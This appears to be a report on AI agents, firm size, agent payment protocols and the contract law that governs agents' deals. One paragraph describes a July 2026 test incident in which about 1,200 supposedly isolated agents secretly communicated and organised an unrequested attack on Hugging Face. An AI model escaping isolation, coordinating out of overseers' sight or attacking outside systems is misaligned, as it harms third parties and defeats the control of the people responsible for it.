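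The paper also assumes very strong competition. Every firm breaks even, and an outsider can replace an entire industry if the change would leave no worker or customer worse off, so the giant firm cannot overcharge anyone. A real giant firm might own data, computer chips or long-term contracts that challengers could not obtain. Hadfield and Koh quote the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profit gives firms a strong reason to keep expanding. Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, rivalry among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent any single firm from taking over. The model may therefore exaggerate how easily a giant firm would form, while leaving out most of the power it would have.

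The model also covers only one side of the choice between making a part and buying it. A firm might coordinate its own agents very well and still buy from outside if buying became cheap enough.

### The case for many small firms

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, focus on the cost of dealing with other firms. They founded Mantix, which builds software for businesses that use agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. In their "headless" firm, a customer tells an AI interface what she wants, a thin layer of standard software passes on the request, and specialised agents from many suppliers compete to do the work.

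The argument starts from the cost of connecting suppliers' systems. If each system needs its own link to every other, twenty suppliers need 190 links and a hundred need 4,950. If they all adopt a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and data, each needs only one link, so a hundred suppliers need a hundred links. Klein and Wieczorek report that developers often connect new tools with little effort through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic, but they offer this as an early sign, not a test of the argument.

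Someone must still check the work. For a job that involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of checking at:

*b* × *k*^*γ* + *d* × *q* × *k*²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier separately. If the same tests serve many jobs, *γ* is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose work must be consistent with the others'. The constants *b* and *d* set how expensive each kind of check is.

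Suppose ten suppliers make the parts of a new brake lever. The bicycle-parts firm can inspect the ten parts one by one, but any of the 45 pairs of parts might not fit together. If changing the pivot means changing the spring, the bracket and the cable, the owner may prefer to have everyone in one workshop. Klein and Wieczorek accept this limit, and expect small firms to do well in research, analysis and other work that is easy to review or reverse, but not in core bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems.

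One objection to the view that AI agents would break firms up is that AI helps large firms too. Williamson's 1967 model explains firm size by how much is lost as instructions pass down a hierarchy. If each layer of management transmits 90 per cent of what senior managers intend, only 66 per cent survives four layers. If AI monitoring raised the figure to 98 per cent per layer, 92 per cent would survive, and the firm could grow larger.

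Klein and Wieczorek reply that this works where knowledge is stable, but that in medicine, law and software a firm's procedures go out of date quickly. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients, while a firm that does everything itself must keep up in every field. They therefore expect firms to break up in fast-moving fields and to grow in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. The bicycle-parts firm is a manufacturer, so on this account larger competitors are a bigger threat to it than smaller ones.

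This reasoning seems stronger against a medium-sized firm than a very large one, since a chain of two hundred hospitals, for example, can also spread the cost of updating its medical guidelines. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they have not tested their prediction against long-run data on firm sizes, and that they assume *γ* is below 1 instead of deriving it.

They also expect a few huge firms, like Amazon's cloud business or the payments company Stripe, to connect many tiny specialists, while mid-sized firms get squeezed. If a connecting company controls identity checks, reputation scores, prices or which supplier gets each job, it can become a gatekeeper and charge more for access. It may also sell insurance against agents' mistakes, which would make it even harder to avoid. One company could then set the terms on which thousands of independent producers trade.

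### Data and dispersed knowledge

Hadfield and Koh give reasons for concentration besides teamwork. As agents work, they produce records that can train better agents, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. A firm that produces more would then have lower costs, win more customers and collect still more data. When businesses use data to predict demand, extra data eventually adds little, but Hadfield and Koh argue that agents can keep learning from quantities of data that would be useless to a person.

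This advantage goes to whoever keeps the records. If the bicycle-parts firm rents its purchasing agent from a provider that learns from every order, the provider gains the advantage, and it also learns from all its other customers' orders.

Agents may also lead firms into new industries, because skills an agent learns in one field can help in another. In *Capability accumulation and conglomeratization in the information age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) treat firms as collections of resources. On this view, a firm with a widely useful capability has a reason to enter every industry where that capability helps. An agent that had learned to schedule work in a brake-lever workshop might also be able to schedule it in a furniture factory.

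Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against one giant planner in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals who know their own circumstances, and that prices let them coordinate without a central authority collecting it all. For example, a machinist may notice that this week's aluminium cuts badly, and a shopkeeper may see customers losing interest in a product. Klein and Wieczorek apply the argument to AI and expect decentralised systems to respond to such local signals faster than any single large organisation.

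AI partly weakens Hayek's argument. Sensors and agents can collect local information that no head office of his day could have used, and a large firm can leave local decisions to local agents. But people sometimes have good reasons to withhold what they know. For example, a supplier who reveals his true costs is paid less. A firm that produced everything itself would also have no outside prices to compare its costs with.

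Markets full of AI agents have a similar weakness. If many agents share a bias towards certain sellers, prices no longer carry the information that Hayek valued. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out.

### How well do agents work together?

Imas and colleagues cite measurements that put current AI well below the giant-firm threshold. They report that Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, because agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check results properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents reduced performance by 39 to 70 per cent on tasks that required step-by-step planning, and that groups without coordination multiplied errors by up to 17.2. Both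 studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier, so they may underestimate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord took a more general approach in *Swarm scaling* (2026). According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match the performance of one. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and their number roughly determines the cost. Because the four agents worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

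Imas and colleagues translate Ord's results into a coordination score of 0.48 to 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the coders and writers in their example. Under their formula, the best firm size would be about 2.4 to 4.5 copies. They think the scores understate the value of AI teams by leaving out the benefit of finishing sooner.

The scores also describe agents working on one problem. A hundred agents can check a hundred unrelated invoices about a hundred times as fast as one agent can, but they could do this just as well if they belonged to a hundred separate firms. A giant firm has an advantage only if its agents make one another more productive, and there is much less evidence of that. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI credited cooperation among agents with under 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, and single agents working for longer with the rest.

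One reason may be that developers copy human organisations too closely. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated office tasks, and also ran real language models on jobs such as repairing software and reviewing legal documents. Teams that imitated human ones often did worse. They lost information at each handover, and their debates added little when the agents made the same mistakes. Agents did better when they worked from a record that all of them could inspect. Copies of a model may be able to pass on everything they know, as Imas and colleagues suggest, but only if someone builds a system that lets them. The low scores may therefore reflect poor design as well as the limits of the models.

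Mollick (2026) goes further in *The Dot and the Swarm*, where he had concluded by October 2026 that AI could learn to organise agents itself. He teaches management and had previously expected people to spend years working out how to do this, much as founders build a company. He bases his new view mainly on using new products, and other experience is more mixed. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. They succeeded, but the browser was far from polished.

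An incident in July 2026 shows why a single score for coordination can mislead. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, exchanged 70,000 messages, and organised an attack by 700 of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown in coordination, since the agents shared false beliefs about the test and neglected their assigned tasks. But the agents also coordinated well enough to carry out a joint attack that nobody had asked for. Agents can apparently get better at working together without serving their owner any better. If so, firms of agents could grow very large while their owners lost control of them.

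### Old firms and new ones

Even very capable agents may take years to change existing firms. Bryan (2025) argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh's survey, that a company's habits, skills, reputation and legal obligations fit the technology it already has. A worker can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but an agent that negotiates purchases needs cooperation from colleagues, suppliers and regulators.

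Bryan imagines a car manufacturer that wants its agents to buy a component from an outside supplier. The agents need information from employees, but some may hide how much the new part would help, because it threatens their jobs or lets managers expect more of them. The agents might then draft a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency. Someone has to sign it, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for a document that no human could understand.

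He compares agents with the motor vehicle. In 1885 a farmer could easily have foreseen driving to market, but the tractor turned out to matter far more. Tractors needed new ploughs, dealers, mechanics, grain stores and often bigger farms, and thirty years later many farmers still lacked most of the benefits.

This is more a reason to expect delay than a limit on what agents will eventually do. It applies less to new firms, which have no old routines to replace. Imas and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning and by Ewens and Giroud which found that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others of the same age and have fewer layers of management. This fits the prediction that firms will shrink as long as AI is competent but coordinates poorly.

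A firm with few employees can still be large. Klein and Wieczorek give the example of WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and over 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014. In Imas and colleagues' model, AI copies count towards a firm's size just as employees do. A company with ten employees and two thousand agents would be large by that measure but tiny by headcount, so they recommend that researchers track firms' spending on AI as well as on staff.

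## How can software make and carry out a contract?

By late 2026, software could find a seller, agree a price, sign an order and pay for it without a human decision at any step. A person still sets the limits beforehand, and software alone can't establish whether the goods are any good. The "headless" firm, in which specialists hire one another through a thin layer of software, would need all these steps to be cheap and reliable.

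An ordinary order shows how the steps fit together. The bicycle-parts firm needs 2,000 springs for its brake levers. The owner tells her purchasing agent to buy either of two suitable models, spend at most $600 and finish by Friday evening, then goes back to the workshop.

### Finding a seller

Sellers can publish their catalogues in a form that agents read directly. One standard for this is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which the payments company Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the standard also covers filling a cart and checking out. A small spring maker may not publish such a catalogue, so the agent would have to read its website and send an email.

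Catalogues for agents can have far fewer active sellers than their listings suggest. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied the main catalogue for x402, a protocol that agents use to pay small sums for data and computing. They found 25,163 listings on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Payments for these listings went to only 811 separate recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites that hosted the listings, only 474 still replied with a request for payment.

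The owner's main decision at this stage is which suppliers to accept. She names three.

### Proving that the agent may spend

A spring maker that receives an order from an unfamiliar program needs evidence that someone with money approved it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, as The Paypers reported in *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

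AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. The protocol's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the company that supplies the card details and to the firms that process the payment.

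If the owner is present, she signs both mandates for one finished order. If she is away, she first signs "open" mandates that set conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" ones for the order it has put together. Her open mandates for the springs might look like this, using fields from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

| Field | What the owner signs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
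| Items | 2,000 springs of model A or model B | Seller |
| Allowed sellers | Three named spring makers | Seller |
| Allowed payees | The same three | Card provider and payment firms |
| Amount | No more than $600 | Card provider and payment firms |
| Payment method | The firm's credit card | Card provider and payment firms |
| Reference | A code that ties the payment to this order | Card provider and payment firms |
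| Agent's public key | Only this agent can use the permission | Both sides |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Both sides |

In the documentation's example, a user lets an agent buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. Nineteen seconds later, the agent signs for a pair at $199. Other mandates can cover repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year within a total budget, so the owner could approve a year of spring orders with one signature.

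Computers will apply these limits literally, so small mistakes can block valid purchases. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, evidently in dollars. A payment company that read the owner's $600 limit as 600 cents would reject any order over $6.

The specification classes the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Predictable code, with no language model, must therefore run both the screen where the owner approves a mandate and every check on the mandate. But the agent still works out what the owner wants and drafts the mandate. If it lists the wrong spring and she signs without reading, the mandate will pass every later check.

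How well a signature proves that an agent's owner agreed to a contract depends on who holds the signing key. In one version of AP2, the owner signs with her own key. In another, the agent's provider signs on her behalf, and sellers accept its signature because the provider is on a list they trust. The seller then has only the provider's assurance that she agreed. Whoever keeps the list also gains some power, since removing a provider would shut out all of its customers' agents.

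None of the ten conditions in the documentation covers the quality of the goods, the delivery date or who pays for a faulty batch. Developers can add conditions, but they have to supply an algorithm that tests each one. Such an algorithm is easy to write for a delivery date but hard to write for a requirement that springs last.

### Bargaining and accepting

The first spring maker quotes 33 cents a spring, or $660. The agent offers 27 cents, and they settle on 29, or $580.

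The protocols do little to support this haggling. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Documentation*, an agent can open, change, complete or cancel a checkout session and choose a delivery option, much as a person does on a website. AP2 leaves the shopping to other protocols. The two sides therefore bargain in ordinary messages, and the seller may also use an agent.

The owner's signed limits still affect the outcome. The card provider should refuse a payment of $601, whatever the agent argues. If the spring maker is unsure whether it can meet her conditions, it can ask the agent to get her approval for the final order.

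The mandate that goes to the seller doesn't include her $600 limit, but the payment mandate does, and the seller's payment processor has to check it. AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could learn the most she was willing to pay. It would learn this too late to use it in this order, but could use it in the next.

To close the deal, the spring maker signs the final order. The agent then computes a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs closed mandates containing the hash. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate also contains the seller's signed order (*AP2 mandates*, 2026), so the signature on the buyer's side covers the seller's signature too. Both sides can then prove that they approved the same springs at the same price,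 although the law determines whether this binds them.

An agent could still misuse the permission by ordering springs from all three suppliers. The specification forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again unless it has received a rejection. This rule works only if the agent obeys it, so a careful card provider would also count how many times the mandate is used.

### Paying

The agent sends the payment mandates to the card provider, which checks them and returns a token that replaces the card number and works only for this purchase. The seller checks the order against the checkout mandate and charges the token. No person needs to act unless the bank asks the owner to confirm the payment in its app.

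The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a simpler permission. Under its *Delegate payment* specification, the permission can be used only once, with one seller and in one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The agent must therefore open a checkout with a particular seller before it can get the permission, whereas an AP2 mandate can come before the checkout. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* adds that sellers use their own payment processors and that OpenAI does not become the merchant of record, the business formally responsible for the sale.

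Cards suit a $580 order but not a purchase worth one cent. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, puts the minimum fee for a card payment at 30 cents plus a percentage. x402 is meant for very small payments. Suppose that the agent wants today's steel price from a data service, to judge whether 33 cents a spring is fair:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The service replies with the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and gives a price, a currency and an account to pay.
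3. The agent signs an authorisation for that exact sum and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, the balance, the amount and the time limit, and sends the payment to the blockchain.
5. The service supplies the data.

In the specification's example, the price is one cent in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth a dollar, and the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds. Each authorisation includes a random number so that nobody can use it twice.

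x402 leaves budgets to whoever builds the agent, so the protocol itself would not stop an agent from making a million one-cent purchases. Developers can combine it with signed limits, and AP2 includes sample code in which an agent pays through x402 while its user is away.

### Checking the delivery and settling disputes

The springs arrive the following Tuesday. None of these protocols can test them, so a machinist measures a sample and decides whether the variation matters.

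Suppose half of the springs are too soft. The AP2 mandates and receipts show what the agent ordered, what it paid and what the owner had allowed. Anyone can recompute the hashes to check that nobody has altered the records. The records are strong evidence if the owner denies approving the order, or if the agent bought the wrong model, but they don't show what was in the box. The specification leaves out how to resolve disputes and how long to keep the evidence. The owner would complain to the spring maker, then perhaps to her card company or a court, where people would decide.

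### How much trade goes through these protocols?

Published counts of agent payments are large, but most of the payments may not involve real trade. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, October 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted over 138 million payments on Base. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or an average of about 32 cents each. They then traced where the money came from and where it went.

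About 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning that accounts paid themselves or sent money around a closed loop. In November 2025, three accounts paid themselves 27 million times. Another 64 per cent of payments passed between linked accounts. One operator gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each. Those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the original source. Only 15 per cent of payments reached anyone outside the payer's known group.

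Facilitators cover the blockchain fees, so an operator can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

Genuine independent trade is estimated at between $188,000, the sum that demonstrably reached an advertised service, and $20.3 million. The range is wide because some linked accounts may belong to platforms with real customers, and some unidentified recipients may be private services. The blockchain does little to narrow it because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised transfer of USDC. The record also doesn't show whether an AI agent or a simple script made the payment. Even $20.3 million over nine months is tiny compared with ordinary online trade. Card payments through AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol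 leave no such public record, so outsiders can't count them in the same way.

### Contracts that hold the money

Researchers proposed trade between programs long before AI agents existed. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler suggested that programs buy processing time and storage from one another, so that prices would direct computing power where it was worth most. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Nick Szabo introduced the term "smart contract" for a deal whose terms software or hardware carries out. He gave the vending machine as a primitive example, since it releases a drink when someone inserts the right coins. Blockchains later allowed smart contracts to hold money. On a blockchain, many computers run the same program and keep the same records, so neither party can secretly change the terms.

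Xu describes how one agent could use a smart contract to hire another for a computation. The first agent deposits the payment in the contract. The second does the work and submits a mathematical proof that it has done so. The contract checks the proof and releases the money, so neither agent has to trust the other.

A smart contract could also prevent some hold-up. If the bicycle-parts firm had locked up the $130,000 it promised the foundry, it could not have cut its offer to $80,000 once the mould existed. But this ties up cash that a small firm may need for wages.

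The hard part is choosing what triggers the payment. A smart contract can check anything recorded on its own blockchain, such as a signature, a balance or a date. It cannot check physical facts, such as whether a hub will crack on a mountain road, so a person or a device has to report them. Programmers call such a source an oracle.

Each possible oracle has a weakness, and the code will act on its report whether true or false. If a courier's scan releases the money, the foundry can get paid for shipping a crate of scrap. If the owner's approval releases it, she can refuse to approve until the foundry gives her $50,000 back, which is the original threat in a new form. An independent laboratory would do better, but both sides have to trust it because it decides who gets paid. A testing machine needs someone to maintain it and choose which hubs to test.

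Computation is an easier case because software can directly check a proof that a program ran correctly. The proof doesn't show whether the customer asked for the right program.

### Making a promise credible

A smart contract makes a promise credible by removing the money from the promiser's control. A program's promise can also be credible if others can read its code.

Suppose that the bicycle-parts firm and a rival agree to swap test results once. For each firm, genuine results from the other are worth $3,000, and keeping its own results secret is worth $1,000. Either could cheat by sending fakes. The firm's gains would be:

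| | Rival sends genuine results | Rival sends fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sends genuine results | $3,000 | $0 |
| Firm sends fakes | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm gains $1,000 more by sending fake results. The rival is in the same position, so both cheat and get $1,000 each, although they would have got $3,000 each if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Because the firms swap results only once, neither can punish the other later for cheating.

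Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) solves this problem by having each side submit a program that can read the other side's program before acting. Both firms could submit this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, send genuine results. Otherwise, send fakes." The texts match, so each firm gets $3,000. A firm that submits anything else receives fakes and gets at most $1,000. Neither gains by switching, so honesty is an equilibrium. Because the programs only compare texts, they avoid an endless loop in which each tries to predict the other.

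The solution is fragile, since one extra space would make the texts differ and lead both programs to cheat. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh cite later work in which agents act on predictions of one another's behaviour. Each firm must also be sure that the program it read is the one its rival runs. Xu suggests using secure chips to certify which code is running. Such certification would be enough for a two-line program, but a firm that knows which language model its rival uses still doesn't know what the model will do.

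Agents may find it easier to agree on a contract that other software enforces. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues tested this with agents that learn by trial and error. These agents could adjust only one part of a ready-made contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues let language models negotiate the terms.

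Six language models each played a board game against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. The two players cross sixteen red, blue and green squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. Players earn 20 points plus 5 for every remaining chip if they reach the far corner, and nothing otherwise. They can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but can break these promises. On average the models failed to supply 32 per cent of the chips they had promised, sometimes because they had run out. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smallest Qwen model.

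The researchers then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreement into code that listed who would pay for which squares, and the game made those payments automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

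Contracts in plain language made things worse. The game kept a record of the negotiation, and a model acting as judge decided whether each move was covered. On the same boards, both players finished only 46 per cent of the time. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they still had to trade. Players with plain-language contracts traded much less, often citing the contract as a reason not to. An incomplete contract can evidently do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

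On the half of the boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot better deals and settled for balanced ones. A business owner in a stronger bargaining position would expect her agent to negotiate better terms.

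Most of the models played each board only once under each type of contract. They date from 2025, so newer ones might bargain more skilfully. The game made enforcement unusually easy because its software could track every chip and move, whereas a contract for springs would still need someone to test them.

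## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract?

An AI agent's contracts normally bind the person or business that uses the agent, even if nobody there has read them. Attribution is the legal rule that determines whose act an automated act counts as. Most ways out of a contract the agent should not have made depend on what the other side knew. A user whose agent makes a bad deal will usually have to honour it.

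### Why nobody has to read the contract

Courts generally judge agreement by outward conduct, not by private thoughts. If the owner of the bicycle-parts firm signs a supply contract without reading it, the contract still binds her, because the supplier could reasonably take her signature as consent. Courts have long applied the same reasoning to machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning explained that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. The customer accepts by paying, even if nobody at the car park knows he is there.

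American states wrote this into statute with the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, and the exception is New York, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

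In their official comment, the drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but they added that courts could read the definition more broadly if AI produced agents that learned from experience.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The signed mandates that shopping agents carry would be good evidence of this. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

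Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. It does not help a business whose own program makes an error.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The text, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers systems whether or not they always respond to the same input in the same way, so it includes agents built on language models.

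Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 6, a court also cannot reject a contract solely because it is written in computer code or because its terms depend on changing data, such as a market price. A smart contract can therefore be a legal contract, although often the code only carries out terms the parties agreed elsewhere.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the act, by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The act can be attributed to that person even if they did not know what the system was doing or did not expect the result.

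The agreed procedure can come from the rules of a platform that both sides have joined. A marketplace could therefore write its own attribution rule for every deal on its site, much as the commodity exchanges Coase described set the terms of trades they took no part in.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers an escape. The other party cannot rely on an automated act if two conditions hold:

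1. The user could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If a twenty-person workshop's AI agent ordered 2,000,000 springs instead of 2,000, the spring maker probably could not enforce the order, because its size would suggest a mistake. If the agent ordered 3,000, the spring maker would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the workshop would have to pay.

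UNCITRAL also considered a rule for determining what a party "knew" or "intended" when a machine acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. The drafters left the question to judges.

### Which countries have adopted it?

Adoption had barely begun by late 2026. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September has no column for this Model Law and so records no enactments of it, though a country may have used the text without being listed. According to UNCITRAL (2026), the model laws that countries enacted in 2025 concerned electronic commerce, insolvency and electronic versions of documents such as bills of lading.

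Mauritius's *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* recognises contracts made between automated systems, but it includes no rule on attribution or unexpected acts, and its amendments take effect only on dates that the government proclaims. More countries may follow through the Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the model law is meant to help Commonwealth members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

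Elsewhere, reformers have mostly not pursued new legislation. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* announced seven new projects, none of which concerned AI agents. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate smart legal contracts without new statutes. Its 2025 discussion paper on AI raised problems of responsibility and the possibility of legal personality for AI, but proposed no reforms. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, though that dealt with harm outside contracts.

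The European Law Institute, an independent body, has been more active, adopting model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. It is also working with UNCITRAL on clauses that businesses can use without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft that the institute had not yet approved, lets the parties choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome". It can mean an act outside the limits in their agreement, an act that was unreasonable to expect, or an act that departs from the settings or objectives the user gave the system. The parties also choose the consequence. In one version the user is not bound, and in another she must object promptly or lose the right to object. Under one option, a business that uses a type of agent the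 agreement does not allow must accept whatever the agent does and compensate the other side for any loss.

### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts?

The best-known case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2 also used a program to trade on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its trading program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, leaving very few offers on the exchange.

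Quoine's system then wrongly classified some customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their debts. It closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. The only substantial offers came from B2C2. Ether normally traded at about 0.04 bitcoin, but B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for times when market data ran short. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, with a market value of about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

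Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed trades were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades had been void from the start because its customers had made a mistake and would never have agreed to pay 250 times the market price.

Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a contract's terms can make the contract void if the other side actually knew of it. Courts can also set a contract aside on a weaker showing of knowledge if the other side behaved unconscionably. But programs made the trades on both sides, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price of 10 bitcoin expecting that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending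 to exploit that mistake. They found that he had not. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine lost the contract claim by four judges to one.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it artificial to look back to the programmer. He would have applied the test of a reasonable trader, who would have concluded on seeing the trades that something had gone badly wrong. His test resembles article 8 of the Model Law, which also takes into account what a party should have known.

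B2C2's program was deterministic, and someone who writes fixed rules knows roughly what they will do. The approach is much harder to apply to a language model. Its developer may have no idea that it is selling ether, and the trader who deployed it may never have considered what price it would ask in a crisis. If courts kept looking for a human who knew, they might find nobody, and the other side's mistake would never matter. Mance's test avoids this problem, but it makes a business answer for knowledge that no one in it had.

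### Moffatt v Air Canada: a chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's message had included a link to a page stating this policy.

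Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

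Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had relied on it. Reports often describe the case instead as holding the airline to its chatbot's promise. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and is mainly useful as an example of how little sympathy a company can expect if it blames its software. Neither Air Canada's chatbot nor B2C2's program chose for itself what to buy, so the harder questions about AI agents did not arise.

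### An agent told only to raise profit

Suppose the owner of the bicycle-parts firm gives an agent access to its bank account and a signing key, and tells it to "raise profit". The firm uses one tonne of aluminium a month. The agent predicts that prices will rise and agrees to buy ten tonnes a month for three years at a fixed $4,000 a tonne, the current market price, planning to resell the surplus. The firm has no right to cancel the contract. The market price immediately falls to $3,000 and stays there, so the firm loses $1,000 on each of 360 tonnes, or $360,000. Refusing delivery would help little, because the supplier could claim roughly the same sum in damages.

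If a human purchasing manager had done this, the first issue would be whether he had authority. The owner's instruction might not have given him actual authority, since a sensible manager would not take "raise profit" as permission to gamble the company on metal prices. But he might have had apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent could act for her. The owner has arguably created that belief by giving the AI agent her company's account and signing key.

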